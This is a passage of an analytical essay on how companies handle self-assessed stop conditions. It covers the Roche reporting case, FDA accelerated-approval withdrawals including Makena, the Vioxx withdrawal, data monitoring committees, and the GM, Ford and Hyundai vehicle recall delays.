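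The European Medicines Agency took about a year to review the missing data and found no important new safety concerns, so it kept its advice to patients the same. The legal procedure took five years. According to the agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*, the agency completed a first report in April 2014, the Commission returned the file for further inquiry in July 2015, and the agency sent a final report a year later.

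On 15 December 2017 the European Commission closed the case "without penalty" (European Commission, *Pharma investigations*, 2017). It could have fined Roche up to 5 percent of the company's annual EU turnover (Van Bael & Bellis, *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation*, 2017). This was the first case under the law that allows such fines. According to Taylor's *European Regulatory Roundup* (2017), the Commission chose not to fine Roche because the company had accepted the findings and repaired its systems, and because the neglected reports did not change the balance of benefits and risks for any of the medicines.

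The last of these reasons judges the failure by its result. Roche couldn't know that the reports were harmless until it had evaluated them, and they would still have sat unread if one of the drugs had been dangerous. The decision also does little to strengthen the incentive to self-report that Kaplow and Shavell describe. If a company can wait for inspectors, cooperate and pay no fine, a regulator can't offer a smaller fine to a company that comes forward by itself. Roche did face five years of proceedings and bad publicity, which may have been enough to worry other firms.

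### What a 90 percent rate is worth

American regulators have also been lenient about routine lateness. When the 2015 study appeared, Rita Redberg, the editor of the journal that published it, wrote that companies had faced no disciplinary action for missing the deadline. The FDA usually sent warning letters. It can withdraw a drug's approval over missing reports, but that would also harm patients who need the drug, so companies have little reason to expect it over late reports. Larger failures have sometimes led to much heavier penalties. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* reports that three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions to four drugs.

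Manufacturers sent nine out of ten reports on time, even though the penalty for a late report is usually small. Fear of punishment therefore can't explain much of their compliance. They probably comply because the duty is specific and repetitive, and because they employ people to carry it out. Firms can evidently build a routine for passing on unwelcome information, at least when disclosing each piece has little consequence for them and the deadline runs from the day it arrives.

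The average is a much weaker guide to whether the regulator learns of a particular danger in time. Suppose 100 drugs have 1,000 reports each, and 90 percent of all the reports arrive on time. If the late reports are scattered at random, about 100 per drug, the FDA will still see nearly every signal, slightly weakened. If they instead include every report for ten of the drugs, the FDA will see nothing about those ten in time. The device study and the Roche case both look more like the second pattern, because the late reports were concentrated in particular products and neglected sets of records.

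The 90 percent figure is also not an estimate of how often firms trip a stop condition. A company can meet a reporting duty without taking the two hardest steps, which are concluding that its product is dangerous and ceasing to sell it. On the other hand, a possible withdrawal reaches senior managers, who are unlikely to lose track of it as a clerk might lose track of one report among thousands. But those managers will also know how much it would cost to stop.

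## Withdrawing a drug when the evidence turns against it

Withdrawing a drug can cost a company much of its revenue, far more than filing a report does. Accelerated approval, in which the FDA lets a company sell a drug before a later trial has confirmed its benefit, shows how companies respond to that cost. The company must choose its measure of success before the trial begins, and the result usually becomes public. Outsiders can therefore count most of the failures as well as the withdrawals, which they can rarely do with other stop conditions.

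### Approval on early evidence

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 for drugs that treat serious conditions and fill an unmet need. For ordinary approval, the maker of a cancer drug may have to show that patients live longer, which can take years. For accelerated approval, it can instead show an effect on an earlier sign, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit.

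The company runs the confirmatory trial on terms that the FDA sets. The FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) lists four grounds on which the agency may withdraw approval: the trial fails, the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, other evidence means the drug hasn't been shown to be safe or effective, or the company promotes the drug with misleading material. The word "may" leaves the agency a choice, so a failed trial doesn't end an approval by itself.

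When FDA officials think one of these grounds applies, they first discuss it with the company, which can then request withdrawal of the approval. If the company refuses, the FDA has to formally propose withdrawal, and the company can contest the proposal. So although the FDA makes the final decision, the company controls much of the trial's pace and decides whether to accept a bad result or fight it.

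The approval covers a particular use of a drug, such as treating one type of cancer. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, a study by the drug maker Amgen, explains that a drug with several approved uses can lose one and stay on sale for the others. For many cancer drugs, withdrawing one use therefore costs the maker much less than taking the drug off the market.

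### How often makers gave up a failed use

Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim (2021), in *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials*, searched for every cancer use that had received accelerated approval by the end of 2020 and then failed to establish a benefit, and found 18 uses of 10 drugs. By July 2021 the makers had voluntarily withdrawn 11 of these uses, the FDA had revoked one over the maker's objection, and six remained on the label. The makers had never completed the confirmatory trial for two of the 11. Of the 16 uses for which a completed trial had failed, makers withdrew nine (56 percent).

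The median time from the announcement of the bad result to withdrawal was 1.6 years, with a range of three months to almost four years. These figures leave out gefitinib, a lung cancer drug. The FDA restricted access to it within six months, but another eight years passed before its maker formally withdrew the approved use.

Some of the voluntary withdrawals followed pressure from the FDA. Six of the 11 came in 2021. That April, the agency asked outside advisers to review six failed uses still on the label. The advisers favoured withdrawing two, and the makers withdrew both in July. The 11 also include the lymphoma drug tositumomab. According to *Makena Withdrawal?* (Brennan, 2019), the FDA had asked the drug's maker in 2011 to withdraw one use voluntarily because the company hadn't completed the required study.

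Resistance from makers doesn't fully explain why six uses stayed. The advisers voted to keep four of them while another trial went ahead, in one case by 8 votes to 0. The FDA gave the other two regular approval. One of these was bevacizumab for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The drug had slowed the disease but had not lengthened patients' lives, which was the trial's main measure. Regulators as well as companies can set aside the measure they agreed on in advance.

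*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covers far more approvals than the earlier count. It follows 167 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still undecided. Of the 31 withdrawals, 12 were for lack of benefit, 10 for concerns about safety or efficacy, and nine because nobody had produced the confirmatory data.

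Among uses that were eventually withdrawn, the median time on the label was 3.8 years if the trial had begun by the date of approval and 7.3 years if it hadn't. Drugs with late trials may differ in other ways, but a company that starts its trial late can postpone a determination for years without disputing any result. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that, as of August 2025, 18 of 67 unconfirmed cancer drugs in the United States had passed the deadline for their trials.

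Patients continue to receive the drugs in the meantime. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* examined treatment for five cancers for which makers later withdrew a drug. Those drugs' share of new treatments fell from 35.5 percent before the negative trial was published to 15.7 percent between publication and withdrawal.

Withdrawals for lack of benefit are much rarer outside cancer. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* examined 57 uses approved between 1992 and 2018. One in five confirmatory trials failed to meet the FDA's requirements, but only one use was withdrawn for lack of evidence that it worked, more than 11 years after its approval.

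### Makena's makers contest the result

Makena is a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who have already had a premature birth. The FDA gave it accelerated approval on 3 February 2011. In the first trial, 36 percent of women on Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent on placebo. Researchers hadn't designed that trial to test whether the babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second one.

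The second trial began in 2009, but its last patient visit was not until October 2018. AMAG Pharmaceuticals bought Makena in 2014 and, Brennan reports, made more than $1 billion from it while the trial was running. On 8 March 2019 AMAG announced that the trial had failed. Wayne State University's *Chair highlights press release of AMAG PHARMACEUTICALS Announcement of TOP-LINE Results* (2019) reports that, among about 1,700 women, births before 35 weeks occurred in 11.0 percent of the Makena group and 11.5 percent of the placebo group. Rates of serious illness or death among the babies were also similar, at 5.4 and 5.2 percent.

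Outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal that October, and the FDA proposed it a year later, on 5 October 2020. AMAG asked for a hearing. Covis Pharma then bought AMAG and continued the challenge, and the hearing took place in October 2022.

By then both sides accepted that the trial had failed to confirm the benefit. Chari (2022), in *Proposed Path Forward While Makena Remains on the Market*, conceded this for Covis but argued that the law was "permissive, not mandatory". Covis's main scientific argument was that the second trial had enrolled lower-risk women. About three-quarters of them lived outside the United States, and they were less likely than the women in the first trial to be without a partner or to have had several premature births. Covis picked out 87 higher-risk American women in whom Makena seemed to prolong pregnancy.

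According to Witten's (2023) *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, FDA reviewers replied that they had found no evidence that these differences explained the failure. They also objected that Covis had run its analyses after the results were known, using a new measure that counted stillbirths and miscarriages the same as live births. Some advisers thought the evidence couldn't prove that Makena was ineffective, and several wanted another trial. But the advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit, and 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market while Covis ran another trial.

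Makena had been on sale since 2011 on condition that a trial confirm its benefit. When that trial failed, its makers argued for another. Covis offered to run a new trial of about 400 higher-risk women over four to six years. It promised to withdraw Makena if the new trial failed, if an early analysis showed that success was unlikely, or if recruitment was too slow after two years.

On 6 March 2023 Covis, which still defended Makena, told the FDA that it would withdraw the drug voluntarily and asked for time to wind down sales. BioPharma Dive reports that the agency refused the extra time. The approval ended on 6 April 2023 (FDA, 2023). Makena had been on sale for just over 12 years, including four years after its maker announced the failed trial. If the FDA had accepted the company's offer, the case could later have been counted as a voluntary withdrawal.

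Financial loss explains part of the contrast with cancer drugs. Makena had only one approved use, so its maker stood to lose the whole product, while most of the cancer drugs stayed on sale for other uses. But olaratumab, a sarcoma drug, also had no other use, and its maker withdrew it three months after the bad result. Roche fought to keep bevacizumab approved for breast cancer even though the drug had other uses. The kind of failure may also matter. Olaratumab patients' disease progressed sooner, whereas Makena seemed neither to help nor to harm, which made it easier to defend.

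### Faster withdrawal since 2022

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a company's confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval. Companies must also report on the trial's progress about every 180 days, and the agency must publish what they report. These changes address delays that companies can cause before the trial produces results.

The law also sets out a faster withdrawal procedure. The company gets an explanation, a chance to appeal in writing, and a meeting with the head of the FDA or a deputy who took no part in the proposal. If the company asks, the FDA must consult outside advisers, unless advisers have already considered the matter. In its draft guidance, the agency says 30 days should generally be enough time to appeal. None of this applied to Makena, because the FDA had proposed withdrawing it before the law took effect.

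Pepaxto, a blood cancer treatment, was the first drug the FDA withdrew in this way. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, advisers had voted 14 to 2 in September 2022 that its benefits did not justify its risks. The new procedure gives a company less to gain from a long fight, but the FDA still has to decide to start the withdrawal.

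### Rofecoxib and the meaning of a warning

A drug with ordinary approval usually has no confirmatory trial pending. Its maker has to judge scattered evidence of harm as it arrives and decide whether to look for more. Merck faced this problem with rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved the drug on 21 May 1999, and its annual sales eventually passed $2.5 billion.

The first signal came in 2000 from the VIGOR trial, which compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller. Patients on rofecoxib had more cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks. NEJM Clinician reports that Merck's researchers attributed the difference to a protective effect of naproxen.

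VIGOR could not settle the question because it had no placebo group to show how many heart attacks similar patients would have had on neither drug. Suppose that 8 in 1,000 patients on rofecoxib have heart attacks, and 4 in 1,000 on naproxen. The trial would produce these results if rofecoxib doubled a baseline risk of 4 in 1,000, or if naproxen halved a baseline risk of 8 in 1,000 and rofecoxib had no effect on it.

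An overview of the trial data raised further concerns in 2001, and the FDA initiated a label change in 2002 to highlight the possible risk. Merck kept rofecoxib on sale and, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*, "vehemently denied" a connection with heart problems until the day it withdrew the drug.

The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial Merck was running to see whether rofecoxib prevented bowel growths that can become cancerous. It compared the drug with a placebo in about 2,600 patients. After 45 patients on rofecoxib and 25 on placebo had cardiovascular events, the trial's outside safety board recommended stopping it. Merck halted the trial on 23 September 2004 and withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September. Merck's shares fell 27 percent that day.

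The withdrawal can be read as a self-assessed stop condition working well. Merck withdrew one of its best-selling drugs within a week, though the board had recommended only that it stop the trial. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* partly supports this reading, noting that large enough randomised trials had not previously provided conclusive evidence of harm. The extra risk in APPROVe also appeared only after 18 months of treatment, so a shorter trial might have missed it.

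Merck's critics count the delay in withdrawing rofecoxib from 2000. *Failing the Public Health* (2004), a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argues that the withdrawal came after many warning signs and that both Merck and the FDA failed in their responsibilities. In Healio's *Merck recalls rofecoxib due to increased cardiovascular risk* (2012), the cardiologist Steven Nissen expected people to criticise Merck for never running a safety study in heart patients and waiting for the danger to emerge in another trial.

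The first reading describes the final week accurately, but the second explains most of the delay. Merck's explanation of VIGOR could have been right, and the company had the money and a reason to test it. The lack of conclusive evidence is a weak defence because it partly reflects the studies Merck chose not to run. Pfaff and Sanchirico's model predicts this kind of underinvestigation when looking for a problem makes a firm more likely to pay for it. That doesn't show that Merck avoided a trial for this reason. Its scientists may have believed their explanation and seen no need for a further study.

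### Letting an outside board judge the data

APPROVe's safety board was a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts that reviews a trial's results as they accumulate. In a blinded trial, the company and the doctors don't know which patients are receiving the drug. The committee can see each group's results, so it is often the only body that can weigh benefits and harms before the trial ends. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), another draft guidance, recommends that members have no continuing financial relationship with the company beyond payment for serving on the committee. People with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too.

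The committee works under a written charter, which should be in place before it analyses any results. The charter or the trial's statistical plan can include stopping boundaries, which set how strong the evidence must be at each review for the committee to recommend stopping. These are needed because each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a drug has no effect, and researchers accept a difference as real if chance would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. If they test once, they will be wrong 5 percent of the time. If they check at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first apparent success or harm, they will be wrong about 14 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold to about 1.6 percent at each check brings the total back to 5 percent.

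Committees usually need less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. If rofecoxib had no effect, two equal groups would show a split at least as uneven as APPROVe's 45 to 25 only about 2 percent of the time. A committee with a 1.6 percent boundary would continue the trial, while one with a 5 percent boundary for harm would recommend stopping. These boundaries are illustrations, not the ones APPROVe's board used. The looser boundary protects patients sooner but stops more trials of harmless drugs.

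This arrangement makes it much harder for a company to explain away a result. The company can't adjust the boundary to suit data it hasn't seen, and the people who apply the boundary don't lose sales if the trial stops. Makena's second trial also had a preset measure of success, but Covis could argue for a different measure and a different group of patients after seeing the completed results.

The company still has considerable control. It sets up the committee, may draft the charter, and can reject the committee's recommendation. US rules don't require a committee for most trials. The FDA warns that a committee needs to see evidence of benefit as well as harm, because otherwise it can't judge whether a risk is worth taking.

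A committee's authority is also limited to its trial. APPROVe's board could recommend that trial patients stop taking rofecoxib, but Merck had to decide what to do about everyone else. A committee also could not have resolved the dispute over VIGOR with a stricter boundary, because the trial had no placebo group. That required a different trial, and between 2000 and 2004 the decision to commission one rested mainly with Merck. The cardiologist Eric Topol, quoted by Healio, argued that the FDA could have forced the company to do the research but had been "a bystander".

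## Deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect

A carmaker seldom gets one decisive result like the one Merck could have obtained by commissioning a trial to learn whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks. It receives warranty claims, complaints and crash reports about vehicles that people drive in different ways, and somebody in the company has to conclude that these show a safety defect. The company then has five working days to tell NHTSA. The same deadline applies to a noncompliance, which is a vehicle's failure to meet a federal safety standard.

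### When the five days begin

The five days in the Code of Federal Regulations run from the determination, which the manufacturer usually makes. In 1971 the truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days instead, still counted from its own determination, according to NHTSA's reply, Carter (1971), in *FMVSR Interpretation*. A firm that decides when the count starts has much less need for ten extra days. The rule was still in the Code in June 2026.

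NHTSA interprets the deadline more strictly. Its *Consent Order* with Hyundai, a settlement over late recalls, puts the deadline at five working days after a manufacturer "knew or should have known" of a defect, words that aren't in the regulation. The order also cites the underlying statute, which places the duty on a manufacturer that decides "in good faith" that a defect exists. *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, by the law firm Honigman, gives carmakers the stricter version, so those that take legal advice have reason to follow it.

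Suppose a carmaker has 50 reports of steering failure by March, its engineers reproduce the failure in May, and its recall committee votes in November. If the deadline for reporting the defect runs from the company's own determination, it falls five working days after the vote. NHTSA interprets the deadline as running from when a competent company would have concluded that there was a defect, so it may have passed in May. Safety Research & Strategies describes a talk in which the agency's chief counsel, Kevin Vincent, warned that manufacturers can't delay a finding while several committees consider a problem. He said manufacturers were the first line of defence because they had the analysts to find defects and NHTSA did not.

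The stricter standard also weakens the incentive Pfaff and Sanchirico identified for firms not to investigate, because the law treats a firm as knowing what a reasonable investigation would have revealed.

But somebody has to work out afterwards, usually from the firm's own files, what the firm should have concluded and when, and this can be very hard to prove. *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, records that in the 1980s the government accused General Motors (GM) of knowing about a brake defect in its 1980 X-cars and failing to report it. The trial took 113 court days, and the judge ruled for GM, according to the later appeal decision, *United States v. General Motors Corporation*. Ford and Hyundai disputed NHTSA's more recent claims that they had acted too late but settled, so no judge had to decide when either company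 should have known.

### From warranty claims to a recall committee

A typical case begins when dealers repair a part under warranty and bill the manufacturer. Honigman advises manufacturers to screen these claims, along with complaints and field reports, for problems to investigate. Engineers examine the failed parts and ask the supplier what changed. A review group considers whether the problem could be a safety defect or a noncompliance and may order tests. A committee then decides whether to recall the vehicles. At Ford, the Critical Concerns Review Group investigates and the Field Review Committee approves the recall.

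Evidence of a serious danger can look weak at the screening stage. If a company put a bad batch of parts into 10,000 vehicles and the part failed in 5 percent of them, it would receive 500 claims. Across all 500,000 vehicles of that model, the failure rate would be only 0.1 percent. An analyst would have to compare vehicles by date of manufacture to see the problem.

The company must also decide which vehicles to recall, and if it leaves out some of the faulty ones, it has missed the trigger for those vehicles. NHTSA's *Petitions for Rulemaking, Defect and Noncompliance Orders; Standards Enforcement and Defect Investigations* (1995) reported that manufacturers had several times had to widen recalls after they or the agency found more affected vehicles. NHTSA therefore began requiring manufacturers to explain how they had chosen the recalled vehicles and how these differed from similar vehicles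 left out.

Recalled vehicles already on the road remain in use until their owners bring them in. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) gives a final repair date within 60 days for 79 percent of vehicle recalls between 2021 and 2025, but those recalls covered only 53 percent of the vehicles because larger recalls tended to take longer. The average completion rate for recalls begun in 2024 was 73 percent. Any delay in deciding that a vehicle has a defect therefore adds to a long wait for repairs.

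### General Motors' ignition switch

GM fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, and the airbags wouldn't deploy in a crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws* reports that GM took 11 years to act and that about 2.6 million cars had the switch.

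Crashes linked to the switch occurred as early as 2005, according to Courthouse News. GM knew by then that the switch could move. The law firm Constantine Cannon, in *DOJ Catch Of the Week*, says GM sent dealers advice on reducing the risk but rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. In June 2005 GM publicly acknowledged the fault but said it was not a safety concern.

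GM Authority (2014), quoting the company's internal investigation, reports that GM's engineers did not recognise the stalls as a safety issue or realise that the airbags would fail to deploy with the ignition switch in the "off" or "accessory" position. They had recorded the fault but put it in the wrong category.

People outside GM were the first to connect the Cobalt's ignition switch to its airbags' failure to deploy. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes how a state trooper named Young investigated a 2006 Cobalt crash that killed two teenage girls. He found the switch in the accessory position and the airbags undeployed. He then found five complaints to federal regulators about Cobalts stalling, three of them from drivers whose legs had touched the ignition or key chain, and a bulletin about the switch that GM had sent its dealers. He concluded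 that the switch had slipped before the crash and disabled the airbags. A team from Indiana University reached the same conclusion in 2007. GM had a copy of Young's report in its files that year, but the engineers investigating the switch did not read it.

By the spring of 2012, some GM staff had linked the switch to the airbag failures. Constantine Cannon notes that supervisors and company lawyers knew this too. GM waited about 20 more months to tell NHTSA. It decided on a recall on 31 January 2014 and notified the agency in February. DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report* says that Mary Barra, the chief executive, learned of the switch problem only after the recall decision.

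GM then hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long (Valukas, 2014, Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*). His team interviewed more than 230 people. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes his finding that the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees" without any identifiable decision-maker. Staff described a "GM nod", an empty gesture of agreement, and a "GM salute", arms crossed with fingers pointing at other people.

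This shows how a deadline can fail when it starts only after someone makes a determination. Each committee could regard the problem as unresolved or as somebody else's job, and the five days did not begin until somebody made the decision. Some employees also told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings. That makes a "should have known" standard harder to enforce, because investigators need records to establish what people knew.

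The years before 2012 resemble Vaughan's account of *Challenger*, in which engineers kept finding reasons to regard a warning sign as acceptable. In the final 20 months, however, people at GM had recognised the danger. According to the Justice Department, GM deceived consumers during that time and failed to make a required disclosure to NHTSA. In September 2015 GM admitted the failure and agreed to forfeit $900 million in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on criminal charges while a company meets agreed terms. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports 124 confirmed deaths and 275 serious injuries.

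The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* objects that Valukas accepted GM's description of the problem as an airbag defect. Stalling alone had led to more than 300 safety recalls in the industry. The group also points out that by the end of 2013 GM had reported to NHTSA 2,004 death and injury claims involving the recalled vehicles.

The argument about stalling is persuasive. The law requires a report of any safety-related defect, so GM didn't need to understand the airbags to decide that the cars had one. If stalling was enough, GM was about nine years late, not 20 months. The number of claims is weaker evidence, because a claim about one of these cars may not have involved the switch. The claims also reflect badly on NHTSA, which had received them and hadn't forced a recall either.

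### Ford's rearview cameras

Ford's case is much less serious, with no deaths or injuries according to Transport Topics' *Ford Hit With $165 Million Penalty on Recall Failure*, and its dates are easier to follow. In late 2019 Ford began fitting a new version of a Magna Electronics rearview camera. Pins bent the terminals inside some cameras during assembly, so the picture could go blank or become distorted. The fault was a noncompliance because a federal standard requires a rear view when the driver reverses.

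Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 20V-575* (2020) gives the company's account of events. Ford identified and monitored warranty claims from February to April 2020. The Critical Concerns Review Group took up the problem on 12 May. It learned that factories checked every vehicle for a camera image, and it had nine vehicles tested, all of which passed.

The tests were weak evidence because the camera fault was intermittent. Ford later estimated that 47 percent of the recalled vehicles had the fault. If a faulty camera misbehaved in one test out of ten, nine randomly chosen vehicles would all pass about 65 percent of the time. If a test always revealed the fault, they would all pass only about 0.3 percent of the time. The warranty claims were a better guide because they covered many more vehicles over a much longer period.

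Ford had meanwhile stopped installing the suspect cameras, at most of its factories on or around 18 May, six days after the review group first met. Factories had closed because of COVID-19, and when they reopened, staff replaced the suspect cameras in stock with ones that held the pins firmly. Automotive Dive attributes the change to the high number of warranty claims. Ford therefore protected buyers of new vehicles about four months before it decided to recall vehicles it had already sold.

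This change gives outsiders a date by which Ford had concluded that something was wrong. It doesn't prove that Ford knew the cameras broke the standard, because a company may replace a part simply because repairs are expensive. GM made a similar change, and the Center for Auto Safety accuses it of quietly switching to a safer part in 2006.

Ford's report says the company discussed the review group's results with NHTSA. NHTSA's *Rearview Camera FMVSS 111 Noncompliance* (2021) adds that the agency had approached Ford first. On 7 July 2020, staff at NHTSA's research centre reported a trend of camera failures in the Ford Escape, and the next day the agency sent Ford five owners' complaints. NHTSA and Ford met on 15 July and again on 24 August, when Ford presented data showing high failure rates for some models.

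In September Ford's review group looked at newer claims, concentrating on cameras that had failed on dealers' lots before any customer had used the vehicle. Those failures were harder to attribute to wear. The Field Review Committee approved a recall of 620,246 vehicles on 16 September, and Ford reported it five working days later, on 23 September.

Ford met the deadline if it ran from the committee's approval. But 127 days had passed since the review group took up the problem, and even more since the first claims. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Ford had issued the recall promptly and included enough vehicles.

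Ford's original recall for faulty rearview cameras missed some vehicles, and Ford added about 24,000 in 2022 and 2024 (Krisher, 2024, *Ford slapped with $165 million fine after botched rearview camera recall*). The last addition was 1,988 Explorers built between 19 and 27 May 2020 (Ford, 2024, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-188*). Ford had given the wrong end date for the faulty cameras, although its own factory records contained the right one. It checked those records during discussions with NHTSA, more than three years after the original recall.

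In November 2024 Ford agreed to a consent order with a $165 million civil penalty. Ford had to pay $65 million at once and spend $45 million on improvements such as better data analysis and a testing laboratory, while the other $55 million was deferred. NHTSA found that Ford had recalled the vehicles too slowly and given the agency incomplete information. Krisher reports that Ford disagreed with these findings but said it had learned from the recall. The order also requires Ford to make recall decisions faster, and an independent third party checks its compliance.

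### Hyundai and Kia's engines

Hyundai and NHTSA disagreed about what counts as a safety defect. Metal debris left over from manufacturing could block oil flow in some Hyundai engines, wear out a bearing and stall the car. Hyundai knew of warranty claims, but when NHTSA raised the matter in June 2015, the company replied that it did not consider the problem safety related. Most drivers heard a loud noise or saw a warning light and took the car in for repair, but NHTSA was worried about cars stalling at higher speeds.

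On 2 September 2015, Hyundai's Technical Committee decided to recall Sonatas, but only those from the 2011 and 2012 model years. For 2013 and 2014 Sonatas, Hyundai extended the engine warranty instead. A warranty pays for a failed engine but, unlike a recall notice, doesn't warn the driver beforehand. Claims kept rising, and on 24 March 2017 the company decided to recall the later Sonatas too, along with some Santa Fe Sports.

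Hyundai reported both recalls exactly five working days after its decisions, allowing for the Labor Day holiday in 2015, and Ford did the same with its camera recall. NHTSA alleged that all three were late. Reporting on time after its own decision is therefore almost no evidence that a company acted promptly.

NHTSA announced penalties of $140 million for Hyundai and $70 million for its affiliate Kia over late recalls of more than 1.6 million vehicles. Hyundai, like Ford, disputed the agency's claims.

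These penalties are modest per vehicle. Ford's comes to about $266 for each vehicle in the original recall, and Hyundai and Kia's to at most $131. If we count only the money due immediately, the figures fall to about $105 and $51. The companies still had to pay for the recalls, so delaying postponed most of that cost and avoided only part of it, such as the cost of repairing vehicles that were scrapped in the meantime. A firm that expects to avoid a recall entirely has much more to gain.

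### How many recalls begin unprompted

NHTSA divides recalls into influenced ones, which follow an NHTSA investigation, and uninfluenced ones, which the manufacturer begins unprompted. The vehicle figures below, from NHTSA's annual report, exclude separate recalls of tyres, child seats and other equipment. Vehicles recalled more than once are counted each time.

| Year | Recalls | Influenced recalls | Share of recalls influenced | Vehicles recalled (millions) | Vehicles in influenced recalls (millions) | Share of vehicles in influenced recalls |
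|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 987 | 29 | 3% | 28.9 | 10.4 | 36% |
| 2022 | 932 | 18 | 2% | 31.0 | 3.0 | 10% |
| 2023 | 894 | 31 | 3% | 34.8 | 8.7 | 25% |
| 2024 | 950 | 40 | 4% | 29.4 | 8.8 | 30% |
| 2025 | 891 | 102 | 11% | 29.3 | 14.8 | 51% |
| 2005–2025 | 14,968 | 1,944 | 13% | 546.2 | 215.6 | 39% |

Manufacturers' self-policing looks better by number of recalls than by number of vehicles recalled. Manufacturers began 87 percent of vehicle recalls since 2005 unprompted, but those recalls covered only 61 percent of the recalled vehicles, and less than half in 2025. The average prompted recall covered about 111,000 vehicles, compared with about 25,000 for the average unprompted one.

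Firms may resist large recalls more because large recalls cost more, as the decision model would predict. But a fault in a million cars also produces more complaints than the same fault in a thousand, so NHTSA is more likely to notice it and investigate before the firm acts. The totals are consistent with both explanations. Either way, the share of all recalls that firms begin unprompted overstates how often they do so for the largest problems.

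An uninfluenced recall can also be late. Ford's 2020 camera recall covered 620,246 vehicles, and NHTSA later penalised the company for making it late. The recall must count as uninfluenced, because NHTSA's figures for 2020 include only one influenced recall of vehicles for a noncompliance, and that one covered 9,392 vehicles. NHTSA had sent Ford complaints and met the company twice before the recall, but it didn't open its formal inquiry until the following year.

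A recall's classification can also change. NHTSA's *2024 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2025) listed 37 of the 950 vehicle recalls from 2024 as influenced. A year later, the count for 2024 was 40, with the total still at 950. The additional influenced recalls covered enough vehicles to raise the influenced share of recalled vehicles from 22 to 30 percent.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Between 2013 and 2016, the years around the GM scandal, uninfluenced vehicle recalls rose from 461 to 861 a year while influenced ones fell from 167 to 58. Manufacturers may have acted sooner because they had seen what happened to GM. The total number of recalls rose by almost half, so NHTSA can't simply have relabelled the same cases. But the fall in influenced recalls, taken by itself, could equally mean that the agency was investigating less.

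The figures also can't show how often manufacturers raise false alarms. In its 1995 rule, NHTSA explained that it rarely if ever decides that a vehicle has no safety defect. If it lacks enough evidence, it closes the investigation and may reopen it later. Honda objected that this left the public in doubt, but the agency thought proving the absence of a defect would waste resources.

NHTSA can also determine that a defect exists itself, as it did for inflators marked DTN60DB in its *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators Contain a Safety Defect*. The agency first had to issue an initial decision, publish a notice and consider public comments. This process gives a manufacturer time to resist, but the manufacturer can't prevent a defect finding indefinitely by refusing to make one.

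### Waiting for another firm to go first

A manufacturer that has decided to recall vehicles may still care which day it announces the recall. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee and colleagues examined 3,117 car recalls from 1966 to 2013 to find out whether one recall makes others more likely soon afterwards, and whether investors punish the first firm more than those that follow.

Recalls announced at random would sometimes fall close together by chance. The researchers therefore used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

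rate today = background rate + the fading effects of earlier recalls.

For example, if there is normally one recall every ten days and a new announcement temporarily doubles that rate, another recall is about twice as likely as usual the next day. The researchers fitted the model to the actual recall dates, which let them sort recalls into leaders, which start a cluster, and followers.

One study found that 73 percent of recalls occurred in clusters. A cluster began after 16 days without a recall announcement and, on average, lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first. The fall in share price was up to 67 percent larger for the first recall in a cluster than for a later one, so the first company could lose $50 million in market value if a follower lost $30 million.

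The advantage of following shrank with the time since the leading recall, and the penalty for leading grew with the time since the last cluster ended. A firm with a recall to announce therefore has a reason to wait until another firm announces one, and then to follow soon afterwards.

This is good evidence of an incentive to time recalls, but it doesn't show how many firms deliberately wait. One company's recall may prompt others to check parts from the same supplier, which would speed up their recalls. A firm might also bring an announcement forward to join a cluster. To measure delay, researchers would need to know when each firm had enough evidence to act, which they can't learn from announcement dates.

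Waiting for a cluster could plausibly explain a delay of weeks, but not the nine years GM took. It also shows a further weakness in a deadline that starts when the firm decides there is a defect. A firm that wants to wait for a better day can postpone the committee meeting and still report within five working days of the decision.

### Are the penalised cases typical?

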